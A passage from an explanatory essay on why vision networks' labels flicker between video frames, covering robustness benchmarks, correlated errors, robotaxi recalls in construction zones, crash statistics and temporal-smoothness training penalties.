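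In the final version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues added CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, and a network trained directly on the worst frame of each set. The networks in the table are ResNet-50s unless otherwise noted. Each pair of figures gives the percentage accuracy on the chosen frames and then on the worst similar frames.

| Training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Drop, points | YTBB-Robust | Drop, points |
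|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5 → 52.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 → 43.8 | 13.2 |
| The same, with noise augmentation | 68.8 → 53.2 | 15.6 | 62.3 → 45.7 | 16.6 |
| Training against attacks (ResNeXt-101) | 54.3 → 40.8 | 13.5 | 53.6 → 43.2 | 10.4 |
| Further training on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 | 15.1 | 91.4 → 82.0 | 9.4 |
| Further training on video frames (ResNet-152) | 84.8 → 70.2 | 14.6 | 92.9 → 84.7 | 8.2 |
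| Further training on the worst frames | 36.2 → 29.8 | 6.4 | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP | 95.3 → 89.2 | 6.1 | 95.2 → 88.5 | 6.7 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two or three points, so small differences between drops mean little. Noise augmentation, which adds noisy, blurred or compressed copies of the training pictures, did not reduce the drop on either dataset. Further training on video frames made the ResNet-50 much more accurate on both. It reduced the drop on YTBB-Robust from 13.2 points to 9.4, but the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust stayed at 15. Drops remained on both datasets even after training on plenty of video, so unfamiliarity with video cannot fully explain flicker.

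The network trained on the worst frames has a small drop because it gets most of the chosen frames wrong and has little accuracy left to lose. CLIP's small drop comes with high accuracy and is a real improvement. Its error rate still more than doubles, from 4.7% on the chosen frames to 10.8% on the worst ones. The ResNet-152's error rate almost exactly doubles, from 15.2% to 29.8%. CLIP makes fewer mistakes of every kind, but it isn't clear that its answers are steadier than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

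*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a later test of CLIP models, used the same datasets but reported the average of the accuracies on the chosen frames and the worst ones. This hides the gap between them, which the datasets were built to measure. A network that scores 95% on the chosen frames and 85% on the worst ones would get the same average as one that scores 90% on both.

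Shankar and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drops. Without the human review, the ResNet-152's drop would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6 on one dataset and 10.0 instead of 8.2 on the other, so dissimilar frames account for only a small part. Video compression stores some frames as changes to other frames, which can degrade them. Leaving out one type of compressed frame at a time gave drops between 10.2 and 14.4 points, compared with 14.6 for all frames. The lowest figure comes from only 415 sets, because many videos had too few frames of the other types. The drop was also spread over most kinds of object, so a few difficult animals didn't cause it.

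Three detectors did no better than the classifiers. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which is higher when they find more of the objects, place the boxes well and raise few false alarms. On the worst similar frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the score fell by 14.0 points for one version of Faster R-CNN (from 62.8 to 48.8), by 12.5 for another and by 15.7 for R-FCN, a related design. When the researchers ignored the labels and scored only the boxes, the drops were still between 10.6 and 12.4 points. So the boxes shifted or disappeared as well, and a tracker that matches boxes by their overlap would be affected even if every label were right. All three detectors are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

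### How a 3% loss and a 16-point drop can both be right

The two studies' results differ mostly because they counted differently. Gu and colleagues looked at one neighbouring frame at a fixed distance, while Shankar and colleagues looked at all the similar neighbouring frames and kept the worst result. Human review cannot explain the difference, since it reduced the drops by less than two points.

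If a network gets ten frames wrong across ten clips of ten frames each, it is right on 90% of frames however the errors are distributed. It gets 90% of clips entirely right if all ten errors fall in one clip, but none if each clip contains one error. Detecting this difference requires scoring each clip by its worst frame.

The two figures suit different systems. The chance of error on one frame matters if a car's software reads a speed-limit sign once and acts on the result. If a single wrong frame can trigger the brakes, the worst frame matters more. The drop misses flicker when the chosen frame is wrong and a neighbour is right, or when one wrong label changes to another. It also counts a set with one wrong neighbour the same as a set with twenty.

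### Errors that come in groups

A simple calculation shows how the errors are distributed. Suppose a network is right on 95% of frames and its errors are independent, as if it tossed a weighted coin for each frame. The chance that it labels a frame and all 20 of its neighbours correctly is then

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

So only about a third of the clips would be free of errors. At the other extreme, if the network got every frame of a clip right or every frame wrong, 95% of clips would be free of errors.

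CLIP is close to this example. It was right on 95.3% of the chosen frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If its errors were independent, about 36% of the sets would be entirely correct, but 89.2% were. For the ResNet-152 with further training on video, the same calculation gives 3%, but 70.2% of the sets were entirely correct. Errors in neighbouring frames are therefore strongly correlated. The network usually gets every frame in a set right, and when it makes one mistake in a set it tends to make others.

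The same figures give a rough estimate of how many frames are wrong in a set with at least one error. If the neighbours are as difficult as the chosen frames, the ResNet-152 is wrong on about 15.2% of all frames. These errors all fall in the 29.8% of sets that contain at least one, so on average about half the frames in those sets are wrong (0.152/0.298), or 10 or 11 out of 21. The same calculation gives about nine for CLIP. If the ResNet-152's errors were independent, the average would be about three. The calculation doesn't show whether the wrong frames are consecutive or scattered through the clip.

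Part of the correlation arises because some clips are harder than others, rather than from flicker. A network that mistakes a distant fox for a dog will probably do so throughout the clip. Whatever the cause, an engineer who assumes that errors are independent will underestimate the chance of a long run of misses. If the network had a 5% chance of missing the lorry in each frame and its errors were independent, the chance of nine misses in a row, enough to make the tracker in the earlier example lose it, would be 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. If errors come in groups, the chance could be many orders of magnitude higher. Short gaps are easier to handle. *Albireo*, for instance, carries a lost object through at most two missed frames, which would cover an isolated miss but not a long run.

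### Measurements from 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 measure flicker in newer systems, although neither repeats Shankar and colleagues' test.

In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, Jamwal (2026) tested networks that label every pixel in drone video as building, road, tree and so on. Jamwal measured the share of pixels whose label changed from one sampled frame to the next. Over 20 frames of one scene, the share was 15.7% for SegEarth-OV, a recent network for aerial pictures, and 25.4% for SegFormer, an older general one. It was highest, at 29.5%, for the Segment Anything Model, which outlines regions without naming them. Jamwal had to name the regions using a simple rule based on their area, so that result may reflect the rule more than the model.

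Because a drone moves, the same pixel can show a roof in one frame and a road in the next, and even a perfect network would change its label. To correct for this, Jamwal used the recorded distances and camera positions to match each point on the ground across frames. Over five scenes, this lowered SegEarth-OV's average flicker from 30.3% to 26.2%, so camera movement accounted for only about an eighth of the changes.

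The corrected figure is uncertain. It gives all five scenes equal weight, although in three of them only 4 to 5% of the picture had usable distance measurements. Errors in the distances or camera positions could also cause the wrong points to be matched and so appear as flicker. Jamwal had correct labels for only one frame, so the study could not determine whether a change of label introduced an error or corrected one. If a quarter of the pixels change label, it does not follow that a quarter of the objects do, because a wobbling outline can change many pixels while the object keeps its label.

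The study also found that a stability score can be misleading. Jamwal divided the scenes into 20-centimetre cubes and scored each by the share of its observations that supported its most common label. In a version with three labels, SegEarth-OV's average was 0.97. But 58% of the cubes appeared in only one frame and automatically got a perfect score, while those that appeared more often scored about 0.87. When Jamwal added small errors to the distances, the average score rose because fewer observations landed in the same cube, where they could disagree.

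Researchers who build video models use a related measure called video consistency. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) describes it as the share of pixels whose predicted label stays the same over a run of frames, counting only pixels whose true label also stays the same. This avoids penalizing a network for changing its prediction when the true label changes, but it does not require the predicted label to be right.

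Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, studied traffic signs, mostly in night-time video from Indian roads. They labelled 50,732 frames by hand and ran their system, Edge-TSR, on a small computer suitable for a car. For each sign that the tracker followed for at least five observations, they calculated

consistency = (pairs of consecutive observations with the same label) / (all pairs)

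and averaged it over the signs. Their flip rate is one minus this figure, without the division by AlexNet's result that Hendrycks and Dietterich use. The full system had a flip rate of 0.69%. Without the rule that locks a label until strong evidence contradicts it, the rate was 2.23%. At ten observations a second, those figures correspond to one change about every 14 seconds and every 4.5 seconds for each sign.

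These rates are much lower than the drone figures, but the two studies measure different things. Even the version without locking took a vote over recent labels, so 2.23% is not the raw flicker rate of the network. Edge-TSR also runs its networks on only every third frame and repeats the last label in between, which would lower the rate further if the repeated labels count as observations. The flip rate also covers only changes of label. In the earlier example, the detector found the lorry in six frames out of ten and labelled it "lorry" each time, so the flip rate would be zero even though the detector missed the lorry in four frames.

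Mishra and colleagues warn that a system which always gives the same wrong label scores 100% on consistency. Their results include a milder case, a variant that locked a label after one confident prediction instead of waiting for several frames to agree. It was more consistent than the variant without locking (98.8% compared with 97.8%) but less accurate (62.6% compared with 65.2%), because it sometimes locked a mistake. On a road, such a mistake could make the system keep reading a 30 speed-limit sign as 80.

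Mishra and colleagues also moved three existing sign-reading systems from a standard set of photographs to the recordings the photographs came from, and average precision fell by 20 to 30 points. The cameras, routes and signs were the same, but the photograph set excluded frames with severe glare or blur, and the video test included them. The drop therefore combines flicker with worse pictures, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

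## Why are temporary arrangements of objects a particular danger?

A transient configuration is an arrangement of objects that exists only for seconds, hours or days, such as the overturned lorry, a vehicle under tow or a lane closed by cones. Engineers can usually make up for a weak network with more pictures, a better map or a longer look, but each of these helps less when the scene will soon be gone. A permanent oddity may be just as hard for a network on the day it first appears, but it leaves more time for these remedies.

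### More arrangements than pictures

Suppose a vision system can recognise 50 kinds of object and 10 relations between two of them, such as "behind", "on top of" and "attached to". Order matters, because a car on top of a lorry differs from a lorry on top of a car, so there are 50 × 49 × 10 = 24,500 possible arrangements of two different kinds. Adding a third kind, in any of the ten relations to the second, gives 50 × 49 × 48 × 10 × 10, or about 11.8 million arrangements. Adding a fourth in the same way gives about 5.5 billion. A million pictures spread evenly would provide about 41 for each arrangement of two objects, but only one for every 12 arrangements of three. Real collections are much less even, because most road pictures show cars following cars.

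Temporary arrangements are less difficult to handle than the number of possible combinations suggests. Many are impossible or absurd, and a network that recognizes a sofa and a pickup can often handle a sofa on a pickup without having seen the two together. The combination matters when it has a meaning that its parts lack. Traffic cones stacked on a works lorry mean nothing to the driver behind it, but the same cones in a slanting line across the road close a lane. A detector could find every cone in both scenes with high confidence, and the car could still respond incorrectly.

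Temporary arrangements are also rare in recordings. If a company's cars pass a spot every ten minutes, they record a permanent barrier there 52,560 times a year, but they make only six recordings of a lorry that blocks the road for an hour. All six show the same lorry in the same position, so they add much less variety than recordings of six different accidents would.

What the car already knows about the place can make matters worse. Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, point out that digital maps often omit temporary speed limits. A map that shows an open lane where the road is closed is more troublesome still, because it counts as evidence against what the camera sees. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

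odds of a closure after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the camera's view is if the lane is closed than if it is open. Suppose, for illustration, that cars find a stretch of road closed on 1 pass in 1,000, and that the view ahead is 100 times more likely with a closure than without one. The odds of a closure rise from 1:999 to about 1:10, a probability of only 9%. A car's software need not calculate this explicitly. A network trained almost entirely on open lanes can become biased towards reporting them, much as the models tested by Li and colleagues reported objects that would have suited a scene but were absent.

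A temporary obstacle, such as a lorry lying on its side, leaves little time to correct a first mistake. A car 150 metres away has fifty frames in which to recognise the lorry, and because errors in neighbouring frames tend to come in groups, it may misread the later frames in the same way as the first. If the obstacle were permanent, engineers could correct the map after one car had trouble, and every later car would benefit, but the lorry is cleared away before they can do this.

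Mistakes in these scenes can cause serious harm because people are often on foot there. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues cite US figures for 2023 of about 101,000 crashes, 39,000 injuries and 899 deaths in construction zones. They also cite an estimate that a pedestrian or road worker has about a 20% chance of surviving a collision at 40 mph, compared with about 90% at 20 mph. Nearly all of those crashes must have involved human drivers, so temporary scenes are hard for people too.

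### A vehicle under tow

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road in Phoenix, Arizona. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

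Waymo says its software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle", which stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track. Waymo's public statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither document suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup, and neither explains what motion the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing, or that it would swing back into line behind the truck, either of which would be a sensible prediction for almost any other pickup on the road.

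The case fits the combinatorial part of the argument, since both vehicles were common types and only the relation between them was unusual. Recognizing the objects is also not enough, because a correct box and the label "pickup" would not have prevented the collision if the software then treated the pickup as a vehicle that steers itself.

Waymo described such an arrangement as exceptionally rare, yet two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. Like errors in neighbouring video frames, the collisions were not independent. The second car encountered the same pickup with the same software, so another collision was quite likely after the first. A single temporary arrangement can cause the same error in every passing car in a fleet.

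### Construction zones and closed lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some had driven at speed into freeway construction zones. In the 2 July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

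In its filing, the company says that in the Bay Area its software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It is more definite about Phoenix, where it says the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, whose account is compatible with either cause. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance and felt the car speed up.

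A closed lane is harder for a car to handle than an overturned lorry in one respect. Laser and radar sensors can detect the lorry as a solid obstacle, so the car can brake even if no network recognizes it. A closed lane may be the clearest part of the road, and only the cones and signs show that drivers must stay out of it. The new software therefore had to recognize construction zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone.

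Temporary arrangements need not always be missing from maps. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so in principle a car could have had information about them before it set out. As part of its remedy, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. No comparable change could have provided advance information about the towed pickup.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected driverless vehicle by 29 June, but the problem came back. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's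 freeways. According to CBS News, the department noted that the incidents had occurred despite the corrective actions after those in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway service in other states.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Press accounts of the filing describe what the cars did but not why, so we can't tell from them whether the fault lay in recognition, prediction or the driving decision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentions only "unusual circumstances" and adds that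 Waymo was still working on the remedy. Waymo filed a second recall the same day over manual traffic control, after a car drove on when it lost sight of the officer who had stopped it.

The two filings do not show whether the cars handled closed lanes better after June than before. They list 13 events over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn, but the counts are not comparable without the number of closures the cars encountered in each period. Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the autumn, or fewer. The recurrence shows only that the June software did not cover every kind of closure, as one would expect if closures vary in more ways than engineers can anticipate from a dozen examples.

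### Smoke, floodwater and school buses

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported the clearest failure of recognition. On 20 June 2026 one of its cars drove into heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire, where nobody had set out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away and came to a stop, and an employee had to guide it out remotely. In its July recall filing, quoted by the San Francisco news site SFist, Zoox admitted that its software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". Smoke is hard to detect because it has no fixed outline to draw a box around. It can also hide the fire engines and hoses that would otherwise identify the scene.

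By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes a failure in floodwater to the driving decision. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software could respond to such water by slowing when it should have stopped, so a better detector might not have changed the outcome.

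Recognition and decision are not fully separate here, because the software had detected only "potentially" impassable water. If a car stopped for every large puddle on a fast road, other drivers might run into it, so the right decision depends partly on how certain the recognition is. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which changed neither the recognition nor the decision. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restrictions had not been enough.

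A school bus with its stop arm out is another temporary arrangement, and again the car seems to have detected it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus retracted its arm. NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software update fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

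All of these diagnoses come from the companies. The filings don't give the networks' frame-by-frame labels or confidences, so an outsider cannot tell whether a network missed a construction zone throughout or recognized it intermittently. The cases are also all failures, with no record of how many tow trucks, closures and floods the same cars handled correctly. They are good evidence that temporary arrangements cause trouble at every stage of a driving system, but weaker evidence that the vision network is usually the stage that fails.

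### How quickly can a camera system recognize a work zone?

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues measured the timing directly, using a system with one forward-facing camera and a small onboard computer. They trained a YOLO detector on ROADWork, which contains more than 5,000 video sequences of work zones. Their software combines detections of signs, cones and barriers, construction vehicles and workers into a single confidence score. When the score is high enough to suggest a work zone, CLIP compares the whole frame with the phrase "active construction site". The software then smooths the result over time and classifies the car as outside a work zone, approaching it, inside it or leaving it.

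On 490 human-annotated sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the work zones. But a detection counted if the predicted interval overlapped the true one at all, so the system could be several seconds late and still get credit. Only 68.7% of its predicted zones matched a real one, and the rest were false alarms.

The warning that a work zone was near was mistimed by 2.7 seconds on average (81 metres at the lorry's speed of 30 metres a second), with a median of 1.3 seconds (39 metres). The average error for the moment of entering the zone was 4.7 seconds (141 metres). These errors include both early and late predictions, so 2.7 seconds is not the average delay. The mean is about twice the median because a few errors were very large. Some of the disagreement may also come from the annotators, since it is often unclear exactly where a work zone begins.

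The system was much better at recognizing that a car was inside a work zone than that it was approaching one. The overlap between predicted and true intervals was 0.47 for "inside" and 0.11 for "approaching". A car can slow down safely during the approach, but a correct label may come too late if the car is already among the cones. Across all changes of state, the system predicted only 43% to within 30 frames (one second) of the right moment.

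Temporary speed limits were also difficult. In a separate 35 minutes of driving, the system recognized 21 of 39 printed signs and made one false detection. It missed signs mostly in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. It read the limit on three of seven electronic message boards, and the other four were blurred or incomplete in the image. The lamps on these boards switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a camera that records its picture row by row can catch some of them while they are off, so parts of the message can be missing in frame after frame.

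These results show that a system can have a high detection rate for temporary scenes and still make large errors in timing. They don't measure what a robotaxi can do, since robotaxis have more sensors and far more computing power. The smoothing may have contributed to the timing errors, although together with the CLIP check it reduced false alarms from 12.3 to 4.2 an hour in another test.

### Scenes that someone stages

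A temporary arrangement can also be a deliberate fake. Security researchers have shown that camera-based driver-assistance systems can mistake a projected image of a person or road sign for a real one, even if the image appears for only a fraction of a second. Other people on the road may not notice it, and nothing remains afterwards to explain why a car braked. This works because a flat image can send much the same light to a camera as a solid object, and a detector that processes each frame separately does not check whether the object was there a moment earlier.

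A laser or radar sensor can often reveal that a pedestrian is only a projected image, because it detects flat road where the person seems to be. Such sensors help less with projected signs, because real signs are flat too. Ignoring everything that appears briefly would be dangerous, since a child who runs out between parked cars may be visible for less than a second before the car has to brake.

### What crash statistics show about rare scenes

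The best reply to these cases is that driverless cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers. The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

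That restriction was necessary because the two groups report crashes differently. During the 2021 to 2024 study period, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in about 22% of the crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the human one, which implies about 4 per million miles for people.

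These judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result, because Waymo would need about 200 crashes instead of 64 to match the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco, except in Austin, where it was 4% above the human rate in a small sample. Waymo supplied its own mileage figures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's more recent claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data shows the crash rate per million miles falling.

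Fleets can also learn from events too rare for most individual drivers to encounter. Waymo began distributing its correction for the towed pickup nine days after the collisions, and all 444 affected vehicles had it within about a month. Its driverless cars covered about 39 million miles in 2024, enough to meet a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles about four times. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover 10 million miles. The benefit to the fleet depends on how widely each correction applies. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on poses it had failed to recognise, it improved on those objects but remained poor at others. The closed lanes of November and the continuing school-bus violations suggest that some of Waymo's corrections have been similarly narrow.

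A low average crash rate means that a crash is unlikely on a typical journey, which is what matters most to a passenger. The average includes rare scenes in proportion to how often they occurred, but it applies only to the kinds of driving in the data. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues also excluded human drivers' freeway crashes. Their result therefore cannot show how safely the cars pass a freeway construction zone.

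Many of the failures described above would not have counted in any case, because a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing has not crashed, however close it came to the workers. Even the two collisions with the towed pickup may be missing from the 64, since they were minor and the researchers judged only 11% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction serious enough to report.

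Rare scenes also barely affect a crash rate, just as they barely affect a network's average error in training. Suppose that 1 mile in 100,000 contains an arrangement as strange as the towed pickup. The 50 million miles would include 500 of these. If the cars crashed there at 100 times the average human rate, or 400 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes would be 0.2, too few to notice in a total of 64. At 1,000 times the human rate, the expected number would still be only two.

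Looking at the rare miles separately would not help much, because there are too few of them. If there are r crashes per mile on average, the probability of seeing none in 500 miles is exp(−500r), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/500, or 6,000 crashes per million miles. So even no crashes in those 500 miles would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below 1,500 times the human average.

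No comparable figure exists for how often human drivers hit a pickup that sticks out from behind a tow truck, and the 899 deaths in construction zones show that human drivers do not set a high standard there. The statistics therefore do not show whether driverless cars are better or worse than people in rare scenes.

An average crash rate is a poor guide to the future when the mix of scenes changes. Waymo added freeways in 2025, which brought higher speeds and new kinds of closure. Cars that share software can also fail together, as seven did on 18 May, but seven errors in one day affect a crash rate no more than seven spread over a year. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, were enough to shut down driverless programmes. To judge how well a fleet handles temporary scenes, regulators would need to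 know how many closures, floods and emergency scenes the cars met, as well as how many they got wrong. Eleven wrong entries into closed lanes, for example, would be alarming if the cars had met 1,000 such lanes but impressive if they had met a million.

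## Can a network be trained so that its recognition changes smoothly?

An object usually stays the same from one video frame to the next, even when most of its pixels change. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to use this fact to train networks to produce similar outputs for neighbouring frames.

Becker's *JPMAX*, from the mid-1990s, used the idea to teach a small network to tell circles, squares and triangles apart without labels. The network saw 12-by-12-pixel pictures in which one shape jittered about for ten frames before another replaced it. Training used a table of nine entries, which recorded how often each of the three outputs was followed by itself or by each of the others in the next frame. The target put 80% of the total on the three entries where the output stayed the same and spread 20% over the other six. A network that always gave the same output would put 100% in a single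 entry whose target was only about 27%, so matching the target required using all three outputs.

The network learned to tell the shapes apart accurately when a picture contained only one. When two shapes overlapped in time, it usually identified only one of them and occasionally gave a wrong one. Becker notes that the first layer only associated views that had followed one another and learned nothing about how shapes move. If larger networks learn in the same way, they could learn from video that a lorry's side and roof belong to one object, but only if some of the video shows the view changing from one to the other. Cameras on cars rarely record a lorry tipping over, though they often record parked lorries as the car drives round them.

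### What a smoothness penalty costs

A temporal smoothness constraint is usually a penalty that training adds to the ordinary one. If f_t is the network's output for frame t, its basic form is

total penalty = Σ (task penalty for f_t) + λ · Σ (f_{t+1} − f_t)²

where the task penalty measures how wrong each answer is, and the weight λ sets how much smoothness matters in comparison.

If a lorry is in view for five frames and the network's confidence in "lorry" is 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, the smoothness term, which sums the squared changes between frames, is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 before weighting. If the lorry comes into view in the fourth frame and the network correctly gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, the term is 0.49. If the network gives 0.2 in every frame, the term is zero, although the network has missed the lorry. The penalty therefore discourages correct sudden changes as well as flicker, and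 on its own it is lowest for a network whose output does not depend on the image.

Labels prevent this collapse. With the usual logarithmic task penalty, each frame that contains the lorry adds 1.61 if the network's confidence is 0.2 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. Missing the lorry in the last two frames therefore increases the task penalty by about 3.0 and reduces the smoothness penalty by 0.49λ, so the total rises unless λ is above about 6.

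Training without labels needs another condition to rule out a constant output. Slow feature analysis, an algorithm by Wiskott and Sejnowski, searches for the outputs that change most slowly over time. *Slow Feature Analysis for Human Action Recognition* (2019) applies it to videos of people. The algorithm requires each output to have a fixed, nonzero variance over the whole video, which excludes a constant output.

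Squaring the differences has the side effect of favouring a gradual rise in confidence over a single jump. If the confidence climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.9 over the five frames, each step is 0.175 and the smoothness term is only 0.12, a quarter of its value for a single jump. With a gradual rise, however, the network's confidence either becomes high before the lorry is visible or stays low after it has appeared. With unsquared differences, the term is 0.7 for both the jump and the gradual rise.

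### How large the weight can be

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, worked out how large λ can be before the penalty favours wrong answers. If the task penalty and the smoothness penalty are both unsquared distances, the true answers have the lowest total penalty whenever λ is below ½.

The hardest case for the penalty is something that is present for only one frame, so that the true values are 0, 1, 0. Lowering the middle output by a small amount ε reduces the smoothness penalty by 2λε but adds an error of ε, so it lowers the total penalty only if λ is more than 0.5. If the distances are squared, there is no such threshold, and any positive λ moves the outputs away from true values that differ between frames. For example, if the true values in two neighbouring frames are 0 and 1, and λ is 0.4, outputs of 0.22 and 0.78 give the lowest total penalty.

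Dutson and colleagues also proved that if λ is greater than the number of frames in a training clip minus one, and the first output is fixed, the best strategy is to repeat that output whatever happens in the scene. They confirmed this in an experiment on sharpening the detail in video, where training on eight-frame clips with a λ of 8 produced an almost constant output. At lower values, raising λ made the output steadier but reduced its quality. With one version of their method, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the average change between frames from 31.8 to 21.8 and lowered image quality from 31.3 to 29.9 decibels (higher is better).

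A weight below ½ guarantees only that a perfect network cannot lower its total penalty by becoming less accurate. If a network recognises the overturned lorry with a confidence of 0.2 in 48 frames and 0.9 in the other two, lowering its confidence to 0.2 in those two would reduce the smoothness penalty. Only the task penalty counteracts this, and only if the training video contains such a lorry and someone has labelled it.

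### Slow and steady features

The smoothness penalty itself needs no labels, so developers can apply it to large amounts of unlabelled video. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Slow and steady feature analysis*, used it this way to improve networks that had few labelled pictures. They applied the penalty to the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its scores. To prevent a constant output, they also penalized pairs of frames from different times if their features were too similar:

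penalty = Σ over neighbouring frames of d + Σ over other pairs of max(δ − d, 0)

Here d is the distance between the features of the two frames, and δ is the distance that unrelated frames should keep. If δ is 1, a network that gives every frame the same features has a loss of 1 for every unrelated pair.

This version still treats every change between neighbours as undesirable. But as a car approaches a lorry, its image grows in every frame, and features that record its size ought to change. Jayaraman and Grauman therefore added a penalty on changes in the rate of change. For three evenly spaced frames a, b and c with features z, the network should satisfy

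z(b) − z(a) ≈ z(c) − z(b)

They call such features steady. If we apply the same idea to the confidences above, using squares, the gradual rise has no penalty because every step is the same size. The penalty is 2.94 for the flicker and 0.98 for the sudden arrival. The flicker's penalty is now three times that of a real arrival instead of twice, but the penalty for the arrival has doubled.

The researchers compared three ways of training on each of three tasks. The figures are percentages of test pictures labelled correctly. Those for the slow features come from the better of two existing methods.

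| Task | Labelled pictures | Guessing | Labels only | Slow features | Slow and steady features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 toys | 150 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 39.2 | 42.8 |
| 397 kinds of scene | 2,382 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 10 human actions | 50 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 21.0 |

Steadiness helped in all three tasks, although slowness had already provided most of the gain. Accuracy on scenes and actions remained very low, partly because the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. With 20 labelled pictures per kind of scene instead of six, accuracy on scenes was 3.2% for slow and steady features and 2.7% for slow features. The networks are also tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for how much it would help a modern detector.

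The largest gain was on the toys, where the unlabelled pictures showed the same toys from many angles. The network was trained to give nearby views similar features, so it could learn that different sides belonged to the same toy. Recognizing an overturned lorry requires this kind of learning, but the camera moved only round the toys and up and down, so the result doesn't show that the network would recognize a toy lying on its side. The unlabelled video for the scenes came from a car driving around Karlsruhe. Such video is easy to collect, but it mostly shows upright vehicles.

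Jayaraman and Grauman tested whether the features were steady by predicting the third frame of a sequence from the first two, and steadiness improved the predictions on all three kinds of material. They did not measure how often labels flickered. Higher accuracy on single pictures suggests the features are more useful, but it doesn't show how the label changes over fifty frames.

### Stability training

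A network can also learn to be steady without any video. In the method that Zheng and colleagues call stability training, each picture x comes with a copy x′ to which the software has added random noise. The total penalty is

L = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

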